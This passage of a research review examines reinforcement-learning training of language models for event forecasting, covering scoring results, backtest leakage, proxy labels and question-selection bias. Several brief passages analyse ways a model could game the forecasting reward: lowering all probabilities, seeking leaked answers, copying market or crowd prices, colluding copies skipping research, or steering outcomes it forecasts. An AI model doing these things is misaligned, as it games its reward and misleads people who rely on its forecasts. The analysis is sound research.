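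Chandak and colleagues also trained the final model on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, because training on open-ended questions alone had not improved its forecasts on yes-or-no ones. On 302 open-ended questions from news outlets not used in training, the model had a better Brier-type score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It named the correct answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models.

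### How much the evidence matters

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date. Other models did the research beforehand and summarized it in the prompt. The model being trained then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and software used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score.

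Mantic reports results on Metaculus's "baseline" scale, a rescaled log score on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. This means the typical probability the model gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

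Without the prepared research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The research and tools raised the score more than training did, since the model trained without them still scored below the untrained model that had them. Mantic removed both together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Levy found a similar limit with much smaller models, which he trained to match Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. Models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at about the same level when given the same short news summaries. When a summary contained a mistake, the trained models repeated it, and a model that can't look for a second source has little chance of catching one. For example, one summary wrongly counted intercepted missiles as breaking the Israel-Iran ceasefire under the market's rules. A trained model's forecast was 100%, while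 the market price was close to zero.

### Training the search as well

AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built on GLM-4.5-Air, searches and reads a dated news archive during training. It forecasts the same event on several dates. For an event due in March, the model might forecast in January, when it can find only a few early reports, and again in late February, when it can find many more. Each forecast starts afresh with the articles published by that date, and the software scores it against the eventual outcome. The 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks this way.

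Across 797 forecasts on 230 later events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The share of forecasts in which the answer rated most likely was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same tools at its high reasoning setting, had a Brier score of 0.624.

These Brier scores can't be compared with the 0.190 in the 2025 Polymarket study, because AlphaBet's scale runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it gives exactly double the usual score, and more options raise the score further. For example, spreading the probability evenly over four answers scores 0.75. Across AlphaBet's test questions, the untrained model scored only 0.040 better than an even spread, and the trained model scored 0.145 better. The trained model still trailed the market by 0.40 on the log score, compared with 0.73 before training.

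To test whether forecasting on several dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with one date for each, which scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before the outcome, and only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The two runs used the same amount of computing at each training step, but the version with several dates saw almost four times as many different tasks. Some of its advantage may come from that variety. Training a version on additional events, with one date each, until it had seen as many different tasks would show whether it does.

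In another version, the model kept a notebook of its evidence and open questions for the next date. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, at 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest the reason is that the reward for each date covered only that day's forecast, so the model got no reward for a note that helped a month later. The same difficulty would arise in training a strategist, whose early work often shows results only later.

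Afifi and colleagues also trained a model to search, but on the live web with filters instead of a fixed archive. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. After training, the model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%, and its attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The limit was three, so some of the untrained model's attempts were wasted. Afifi and colleagues attribute the drop in searches to the model repeating fewer of them after an empty or blocked result.

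They report that their model beat every frontier model they tested, with an average Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than both. The test was hard because the team excluded questions with a market price below 10% or above 90% and hid the price from the models. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and the market scored 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, far more than training improved scores in any of the team's experiments. The test therefore supports a claim about better calibration, but it doesn't show that the trained model could forecast such questions usefully on its own.

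### Finding evidence, reading it and stating a probability

To separate the effects of better searching and better reporting, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training. They gave each set to four models that couldn't search, and also had those models forecast without any articles. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, on AlphaBet's scale.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
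|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models forecast better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles that the trained model had found, so those articles were more useful in general and not just to the model that chose them. Given the same articles, the trained GLM beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from how the model used its evidence.

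The last column shows that much of this larger gain didn't depend on evidence, since the trained model was still 0.035 better when given only the question. The total improvement, with each model using its own articles, was 0.074. If the parts add up, roughly half of that came from better default probabilities, a third from better use of articles and a fifth from better searching. They may not add up exactly, because a habit that helps when there is no evidence might help less when there is plenty.

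The trained model's better defaults seem to consist mainly of caution when it has little information. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, which is worse than the 0.771 for an even spread of probability. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as an even spread.

Ye and colleagues also tried the OpenForecaster training method on GLM-4.5-Air. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before this training, and its Brier score on the main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. It did better than before on a second test, the FutureX benchmark. Ye and colleagues are a rival team, so their comparison may not show the method at its best. Still, it suggests that a model trained on articles chosen for it can become worse at searching for articles itself.

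### Whether the models mostly learned base rates and caution

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can earn a forecasting reward without proper reasoning more easily than it can most other rewards in reinforcement learning. A model whose probabilities are generally too high can improve its score by lowering all of them, without learning anything about which events will happen.

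Base rates alone can't explain Mantic's result. Always answering with the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8% scores 22.3 on the Metaculus scale. The untrained model was already 16 points above that, and training added 7 more. But a model can beat the base rate and still overstate most of its probabilities, so a good deal of the 7-point gain could come from simply correcting that overstatement.

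A rough estimate from the published figures for *Future-as-Label* is that correcting the untrained model's probabilities, with no new insight into any event, could have achieved about two-thirds of the gain in Brier score on both tests. Suppose someone sorted the model's Metaculus forecasts into the ten groups used to measure calibration, and shifted each group so that its average matched how often its events happened. Each group's Brier score would improve by the square of the gap between the two. The average gap was 0.218, and the average of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so the overall improvement would be at least 0.047. Training improved the score by 0.068. On the generated questions, the same calculation gives at least 0.030, compared with an actual improvement of 0.045. The estimate somewhat favors correction because it uses the test outcomes to choose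 the shifts, which a developer would have to estimate from earlier questions.

Other evidence, including the comparison of five scoring rules, suggests that correcting a model's probabilities matters a great deal. Afifi and colleagues trained one version without search or market prices, and its calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103, about as much as with search. Xu and colleagues describe a separate program that adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards, and it outperformed training the model specifically for forecasting.

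The clearest evidence that training can teach more than caution comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that a hypothesis was true, such as whether a drug would reduce the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the decisive one. Exactly half of the hypotheses were true by design, so knowing the base rate did not help.

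Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities were so poor that their Brier scores were no better than those for always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three ways. The best version, which produced a probability directly instead of writing one in text, had a Brier score of 0.177. It also ranked hypotheses better than the frontier models, giving a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Opus 5 and 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising or lowering all the probabilities together could not have produced that gain, because it would not change the ranking.

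When Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept its calibration but lost most of its advantage in ranking true hypotheses above false ones. They also found that a standard statistical adjustment to an untrained model's probabilities came close to the trained models' calibration, although it couldn't improve the ranking. The study used hypotheses about cells rather than news events, and its best-scoring model was trained with ordinary supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the pattern fits the forecasting results. Models quickly learn how confident to be, and this carries over to new subjects, but learning which events are more likely takes knowledge of the particular field.

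Caution is still useful, because someone who acts on an 80% forecast for events that happen half the time will make serious mistakes. But a developer can get much of that benefit by adjusting the untrained model's probabilities, at a small fraction of the cost of training. The main comparisons in the six efforts pit the trained model against an untrained one without this adjustment, so they overstate what reinforcement learning itself contributed.

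### Whether frontier laboratories train on forecasts

None of the six efforts trained a leading company's own frontier model. In March 2026, Mantic wrote that the models most successful in forecasting tournaments, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, had not been explicitly trained for forecasting "to our knowledge". Mantic is an outsider, and the laboratories may do such training without announcing it. Two Google DeepMind researchers joined Lee and colleagues in calling for large-scale training on event forecasts, but only as advisers, so their involvement is evidence of interest but not of company policy.

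Outsiders have trained at least one of OpenAI's closed models. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a forecasting bot built on o4-mini, which was trained through a service that lets OpenAI's customers train its models on rewards they define. In a live Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, the bot averaged −0.7 points on yes-or-no questions, slightly worse than random guessing, while a simpler bot without the training averaged +2.4. The trained bot did better on questions with numerical answers, scoring 14.6 points to 9.3. The paper reports only low to medium confidence in these results because the sample was small. The trained bot also divided its work among several agents, so training was not the only difference between the two bots.

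### What backtests leave open

Apart from that tournament, the results above come mostly from backtests. Even a careful backtest can leak information about the outcome. Mantic's training questions, for example, run to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. A model that trains on research about late 2025 may learn what happened a few months earlier. Both studies by Turtel and colleagues avoid this by testing only on later forecast dates.

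Live forecasts avoid the problem of leaked answers, and the developers of some trained models have begun to publish them. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* acknowledges that backtests are "never perfect" and reports that the company's model had a better Brier score, better calibration and higher profit than every other language model it tested. In July 2026, Lightning Rod Labs reported that a later model had come close to the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, on the public benchmark ForecastBench. The company sells these models and chose which results to publicize, but the results suggest that leaked answers do not explain all of the gains.

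A backtest also can't show how a model behaves when its forecasts have consequences, because the events it uses have already happened. *Future-as-Label* lists feedback after deployment as something it did not evaluate. None of these tests would have revealed whether a model had learned to prefer forecasts it could help fulfill.

The forecast horizons were also short, ranging from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label* and from 7 to 90 days in the study by Afifi and colleagues. Decisions such as whether to build a factory or sign an alliance depend on events years away, and researchers have not yet shown that training on questions that resolve within weeks or months improves forecasts of such events.

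## How long outcomes take and what can stand in for them

A model can learn from a forecast only after the question resolves, so the time between forecast and resolution (the horizon) limits how often training can correct the model.

| Horizon | Rounds of feedback in a year | Time needed for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 365 | 100 days |
| One week | 52 | About 2 years |
| One year | 1 | 100 years |
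| Ten years | 0.1 | 1,000 years |

In each round, the model forecasts, waits for the outcomes and learns from them before forecasting again. Asking more questions at once makes a round more informative but doesn't make the outcomes arrive sooner. Suppose a developer asked a model 1,000 independent ten-year questions today, about the number needed to tell an honest forecast of 20% from one of 25%. The first correction would come in December 2036, and the developer would find out in 2046 whether that correction had worked. With a new batch every day, results would arrive daily from 2036 onwards, but each would be for a ten-year-old model. Long-range questions are also less likely to be independent, because one war or financial crisis can decide many of them.

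The decisions that matter most, such as whether to join an alliance, often depend on these slow outcomes. Questions that resolve quickly are a poor substitute when the main concern is a rare disaster. A war with a 1% chance of starting in any given year has only about a 0.02% chance of starting in a given week, and the reward in *Future-as-Label* can't distinguish risks below 0.1% from zero.

### Forecasting the past

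Backtesting removes the wait because the outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes live forecasts as the best test, but explains that researchers use backtests because a live test can take months or years.

A backtest can only use questions that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, because that text may cover anything that happened earlier. The cutoff also limits the forecast horizon. If a developer trains a model with a January 2026 cutoff on forecasts in December 2026, the longest forecast it can make without hindsight is 11 months. A ten-year question from 2016 that resolved in summer 2026 meets the requirement, but the model can't forecast it as if from 2016, because its training text covers most of the years in between. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues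 trained on forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, a span of about seven months.

This usable period is getting shorter. Paleka and colleagues show that developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. Each new model therefore has fewer resolved questions to learn from, and those questions have shorter horizons. If developers began to update their models' knowledge continuously, backtesting might become impossible. A developer could lengthen the usable period by training a model only on old text, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, note that such a model would be too outdated to stand in for a current one.

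### How answers leak into a backtest

Many backtests that let the model search the web rely on the search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize.

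El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, searched for about 100 pages on each with the filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model check the pages for later information. With Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major clue to the outcome, and 41% had a page that gave the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

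Some of these pages had changed since publication. A missile database published in 2017 had added launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had not changed, but its "related articles" box contained a headline from December 2023 that revealed the answer to a question about North Korean missile tests. Other pages showed the wrong date. Even an omission can reveal an answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war.

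To measure how much such pages help, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major clues or the answer. The difference between these scores overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which the search had found the answer, and a real search would mix the revealing pages with dozens of clean ones.

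*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes a much smaller problem. The developers checked 502 search records by hand and found leaks in 25, of which their automated checker had caught 16. Removing every question the checker flagged changed the Brier score by at most 0.001. The two studies counted different things: *AIA Forecaster* examined the excerpts the forecaster received from individual searches, while the other study looked for a single bad page among about a hundred. The damage probably depends on how much of each page the model reads and how well the developer filters it.

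Filters can't correct the order of search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. They suspect that modern search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later. A frozen archive like the one used to train AlphaBet keeps out later edits, but searching it with a modern ranking method could still introduce this bias. Leaks are also worse for older forecast dates, because pages have had longer to change. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, so backtests with longer horizons need more protection.

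Leaks do more harm in training than in testing. A leak in a test inflates the score, but a leak in training would reward the model for looking for pages that reveal the answer. No such pages exist when it forecasts real future events.

A model's training data can also include the outcome, even when the outcome came after the stated cutoff, because stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, whose answers denied any knowledge of events after October 2023. When their prompt gave the cutoff as November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, though the date may have been a guess based on earlier reports of the plans.

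Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose an event happened, and the forecast without any memory of it would have been 20%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16. In general, moving a fraction w of the way towards the outcome multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². Zhang and Stadie use this formula to show that half of the leaked information gives 75% of the benefit of remembering the answer perfectly. The benefit is largest for surprising outcomes, which best test a forecaster.

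Researchers usually check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested this method on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, yet four of the models scored significantly higher on the earlier half of their questions, which researchers take as a sign of leakage. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later months.

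They instead look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because general knowledge goes out of date gradually but remembered outcomes stop there. They also compare a model with another whose earlier cutoff rules out leakage. With these methods they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. Remembered answers may therefore be a smaller problem than search, although news that takes time to reach the training text could hide some of the leakage.

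Training a model on later events can also reveal to it how earlier questions turned out, as may have happened in Mantic's backtest. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then always forecasts from just after the last event it learned about, so it practises only short-term forecasts.

Finally, a question's presence in the data can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question has resolved can work out that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by this kind of deduction, without forecasting. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer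 could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

### Training on tomorrow's events

Live questions avoid all these leaks. Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, a system that issues questions each evening about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. They trained three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight days, updating each model once a day. Then, on a single day, they tested the original models and the versions saved after each day of training on the same 500 questions, so that no version had access to fresher news than another.

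Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, and the gains appeared in most subject areas. The trained models also did better on a separate set of harder questions, some of them multiple-choice or numerical, over five days. In some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

These results show that a model can learn from outcomes as they happen, but they don't show how much it learns about the world. On average, 36% of the questions had no published answer by the following evening. At that rate, eight days would provide about 2,600 scored questions, enough to correct large, consistent errors in a model's probabilities but not small ones. Han and colleagues also let the models visit prediction markets, which they acknowledge could give the models a substantial advantage, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up market prices.

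The same system could train on questions about events a year away, but the first update would come after 12 months, when a newer model would probably have replaced the one in training. AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates, which gets more training out of each outcome but doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. Live training may also give a capable model a way to influence the outcome.

### Market prices as labels

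Developers who don't want to wait for an outcome can score a forecast against a substitute that is available now. The simplest is a market price, which Levy used to train small models. A price exists as soon as people trade, even if the question will take ten years to resolve.

Rewarding a model for matching the market price works badly when the market is wrong. Suppose the market puts an event at 60%, but a careful reading of the evidence supports 20%, and 20% is right. A model rewarded on outcomes would average 0.84 for forecasting 20% and 0.68 for forecasting 60%. If the reward depends on distance from the price, a forecast of 60% earns 1 and a forecast of 20% earns 0.84. Training would then teach the model to repeat the market's mistake, because any departure from the price would lower its reward.

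A model that can find the price doesn't need to understand the question. Paleka and colleagues raise this problem with ForecastBench, which scores unresolved questions against human crowd forecasts, so a system can match the standard by copying the crowd. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd instead. That would reward insight, but it can't be measured until the questions resolve.

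### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that can't be resolved for decades, or at all. The method divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it carefully too.

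They tested the method on ten questions, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of June 2021, which resolved within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier-style accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw for prizes. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where more negative is better.

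| What the prize rewarded | Error in the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, the group that predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did as well as the group that predicted the outcome, and on the second it did slightly worse. Both groups clearly beat the third group.

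Karger and colleagues then used the method to compare policies. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under each of 13 options. As with the Iran talks, most of these conditional forecasts could never resolve, but each could receive a reciprocal score. Reciprocal scoring therefore has an advantage over outcome rewards for training a model to compare actions.

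The method rewards the truth only as long as the other forecasters are expected to find it. In the model that Karger and colleagues use to explain it, a forecaster cares partly about being right and partly about the prize. If T is the forecaster's own estimate and M is the answer expected from the others, the best report is

(αT + πM) / (α + π)

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Someone who believes 20%, expects the others to say 60% and gives both aims equal weight will report 40%. A model trained only on this reward has no separate incentive to be right, so α is zero and its best report is 60%. When the crowd is wrong in a predictable way, reciprocal scoring has the same fault as a market price.

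Scoring forecasters on how closely they match each other can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues describe three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize if their answers match. They could match by all doing serious research or by all answering zero. The remedy is to include at least one person everyone knows to be diligent. Forecasters also gain nothing from evidence that the other side hasn't seen, but large teams help with this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

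Fifty copies of one AI model would provide much weaker protection than 50 independent readers, because the copies tend to run similar searches and make similar mistakes. They could also agree on an answer without doing any research.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Xu and colleagues list consistency checks among the ways to evaluate a forecaster without outcomes. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely within ten years than within five. A developer could check thousands of such pairs of forecasts immediately, including pairs about the distant future.

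These consistency checks don't penalize a model for disagreeing with the crowd, but they don't reward accuracy either. If the true probability is 20%, a model that gives 20% for yes and 80% for no passes, and so does one that gives 60% and 40%. A model that answers 50% to every question passes both checks. Consistency checks can expose some mistakes, but a model rewarded only for consistency would learn to be coherent without learning anything about the world.

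Stricter checks need assumptions that may be false. If the risk of nuclear war is constant and independent from year to year, a 1% annual chance becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, over a century. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to extend people's five-year forecasts to 10 and 25 years. People's actual forecasts for those periods differed from these extrapolations by 8 percentage points on average. Muddled thinking may explain some of that gap, but a forecaster with good reason to expect the risk to change would also fail the check.

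### How well people forecast 10 and 25 years ahead

If none of these substitutes is reliable, a developer can train on questions that resolve soon and hope the skill carries over to long-range ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lists this among the approaches to long-term forecasting, but describes the carryover as an assumption. Evidence is scarce because a proper study takes at least a decade, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, and old forecasts are often too vague to score.

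In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 47 people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which national borders would change. The forecasts were precise enough to check, which is rare, and the researchers scored them in 2022. The base-rate forecast in the table of Brier scores has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody knew beforehand.

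| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores worsened over longer periods, partly because more changes happened and rare changes are easier to score well on. Comparing them with the base rate allows for this. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' Brier score was still about half the base rate's, while everyone's advantage on borders had shrunk to about a tenth. The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the others.

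That is real foresight, but the test was narrow and favourable. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and the successes all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The study offers some evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Nuclear experts did better than non-experts at both five and 25 years, whereas border experts had no advantage at any horizon. But these results compare groups on two topics and don't show whether the individuals who scored best at five years also scored best at 25. The horizons also overlap, so the long-range results partly repeat the short-range ones. For example, Pakistan's 1998 test counted as a success at 5, 10 and 25 years for anyone who had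 predicted it in 1997.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a newer tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The short-range scores therefore give little reason yet to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

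Even a clear difference in track records may not help with the longest questions. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear experts said 5% and the non-experts 13%, and the experts scored better because no one used one. For the next hundred years, a question that resolves in 2097, the two groups gave nearly the same forecast, with the experts at 40% and the non-experts at 42%.

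## How the choice of questions biases the signal

Training sets leave out questions that haven't resolved yet, such as one that resolves in 2097, and many others. These omissions affect what a model learns because the reward depends only on the questions in the set. If most of those questions resolve no, the model gets a higher reward by giving low probabilities, even if similar events outside the set happen often.

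### How a question gets into a training set

The question about Trump meeting Iranian representatives by 30 June passed four filters. People found it interesting enough to bet on, someone could word it precisely, it resolved before the researchers collected their data, and the ruling was clear. Related questions would have failed at least one of these. "Will the talks make the region safer?" can't be worded precisely. "Will Iran have a nuclear weapon in 2040?" resolves too late. Whether Iran's negotiators ever meant to sign an agreement may never become public.

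These filters remove most candidate questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company research, and kept 1,499. Other models graded the drafts, and a question was kept only if it got the top grade for quality and clarity and the grader rated it very certain that software could look up the answer.

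For OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues kept 7% of about 745,000 draft questions. They rejected 60% at the first check, mostly because the source article did not clearly settle the answer. They later removed all questions with numerical answers, which left none about quantities. About 45% of the remaining answers are people's names, and another 20% are places.

Researchers who use prediction markets often drop questions that few people have forecast. More than half of the questions that resolved each month on Manifold, a play-money market, had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?", but Paleka and colleagues found that this filter also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly.

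Questions can also be selected for how well they separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Mantic passed over a more recent Metaculus tournament as a test set because strong and weak forecasters had scored too similarly on it, according to its Thinking Machines post. That makes sense for comparing models, but it favours events that skilled forecasters can predict, so the scores may overstate how predictable events are in general.

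### Why early answers are mostly yes

Suppose a developer has 100 questions about whether particular events will happen within a year. Thirty will resolve yes, on dates spread evenly over the year. The other 70 will resolve no, but only on the last day, because until then the events could still happen.

| Time since the questions opened | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Still open | Share of resolved questions that are yes |
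|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 | 0 | 85 | 100% |
| 12 months | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% |

If the developer collects the resolved questions after six months, every answer is yes, and a model trained on them would learn to forecast 100%. On new questions of the same kind, always forecasting 100% would give an average Brier score of 0.70, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 30%.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event. Whenever some deadlines were still in the future, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low on the resolved questions. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus and found 35 that were not yet due when the data was collected. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes answers, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift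 was small because Metaculus had years of finished questions to dilute the early ones. A developer limited to the months since a model's knowledge cutoff has far fewer finished questions, so the bias could be larger.

The direction of the bias depends on the wording. "Will the ceasefire hold all year?" can resolve early only to no.

Developers can correct this bias by selecting questions by their scheduled closing date. In the example, the developer would wait the full year and use all 100. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this rule to its market questions, using only those that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 and were originally due to resolve in that period. The drawback is that developers have to set aside or discard some questions with known answers.

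The bias can return even in a complete set of questions. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against sorting questions by how long the event actually took to happen. Of the 100 questions, all 15 that resolved in the first half of the year resolved yes, compared with only 15 of the other 85 (18%). If a developer trained a separate model on each group, the first would wrongly learn that events expected soon always happen.

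Lehmann prefers to ask for a probability for each period instead of one for the whole year. A forecaster might say 15% within six months and 30% within twelve. After six months, the developer can score the first number on all 100 questions, because it is clear by then that 15 of the events happened and 85 did not. This removes the bias and halves the wait for the first feedback. Mantic's model already estimates when an event will happen, so developers could train such a model this way.

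### Why finished sets are mostly no

In a set of yes-or-no questions, "no" is usually the more common answer once every deadline has passed. The table compares four sets. The first is a sample of 200 market questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The third is the training set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare five scoring rules.

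| Question set | Share resolving yes | Brier score for always answering that share |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 12% | 0.106 |
| Metaculus AI tournament, early 2025 | 18.8% | 0.153 |
| Five-rule comparison, training set | 27.0% | 0.197 |
| Bosse and colleagues' generated questions | 29.1% | 0.206 |

Many forecasting questions resolve no partly because people tend to ask about change, and most things don't change before a given deadline. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. Many such plans are only slow, but a question with a short deadline resolves no whether the plan is delayed or fails. A model trained on these questions could learn that announced plans rarely happen, which would mislead a company using it to decide whether to prepare for a new European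 regulation.

Markets also split one contest into many questions. If 100 cardinals could become pope, asking about each one separately produces 99 answers of "no" and one "yes". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excludes such groups of questions from its test, while *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) combines each group into one question with several options.

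When most questions in a set resolve no, low forecasts score well even if they show no insight. On Mantic's Metaculus test, forecasting 18.8% on every question earned a score of 22.3. That forecast gains 70 points when a question resolves no and loses 141 when it resolves yes, so the score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes.

Comparisons of Brier scores from different question sets therefore mean little without a base-rate baseline for each set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on Bosse and colleagues' questions, 0.072 better than a forecaster who always answered with that set's base rate. But someone who knew nothing about the individual events could have scored 0.106 on the ForecastBench sample, which looks better, by answering 12% to every question.

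One base rate for a whole set can still be too easy to beat. Paleka and colleagues consider a set in which half the questions are coin flips and half are rare events with a 5% chance. Always answering the overall rate of 27.5% gives a Brier score of 0.199. A model that can only tell the two kinds of question apart, and answers 50% or 5%, scores 0.149. That improvement of 0.05 is more than twice what training with the Brier score achieved in the five-rule comparison. A fairer baseline would use a separate base rate for each kind of question.

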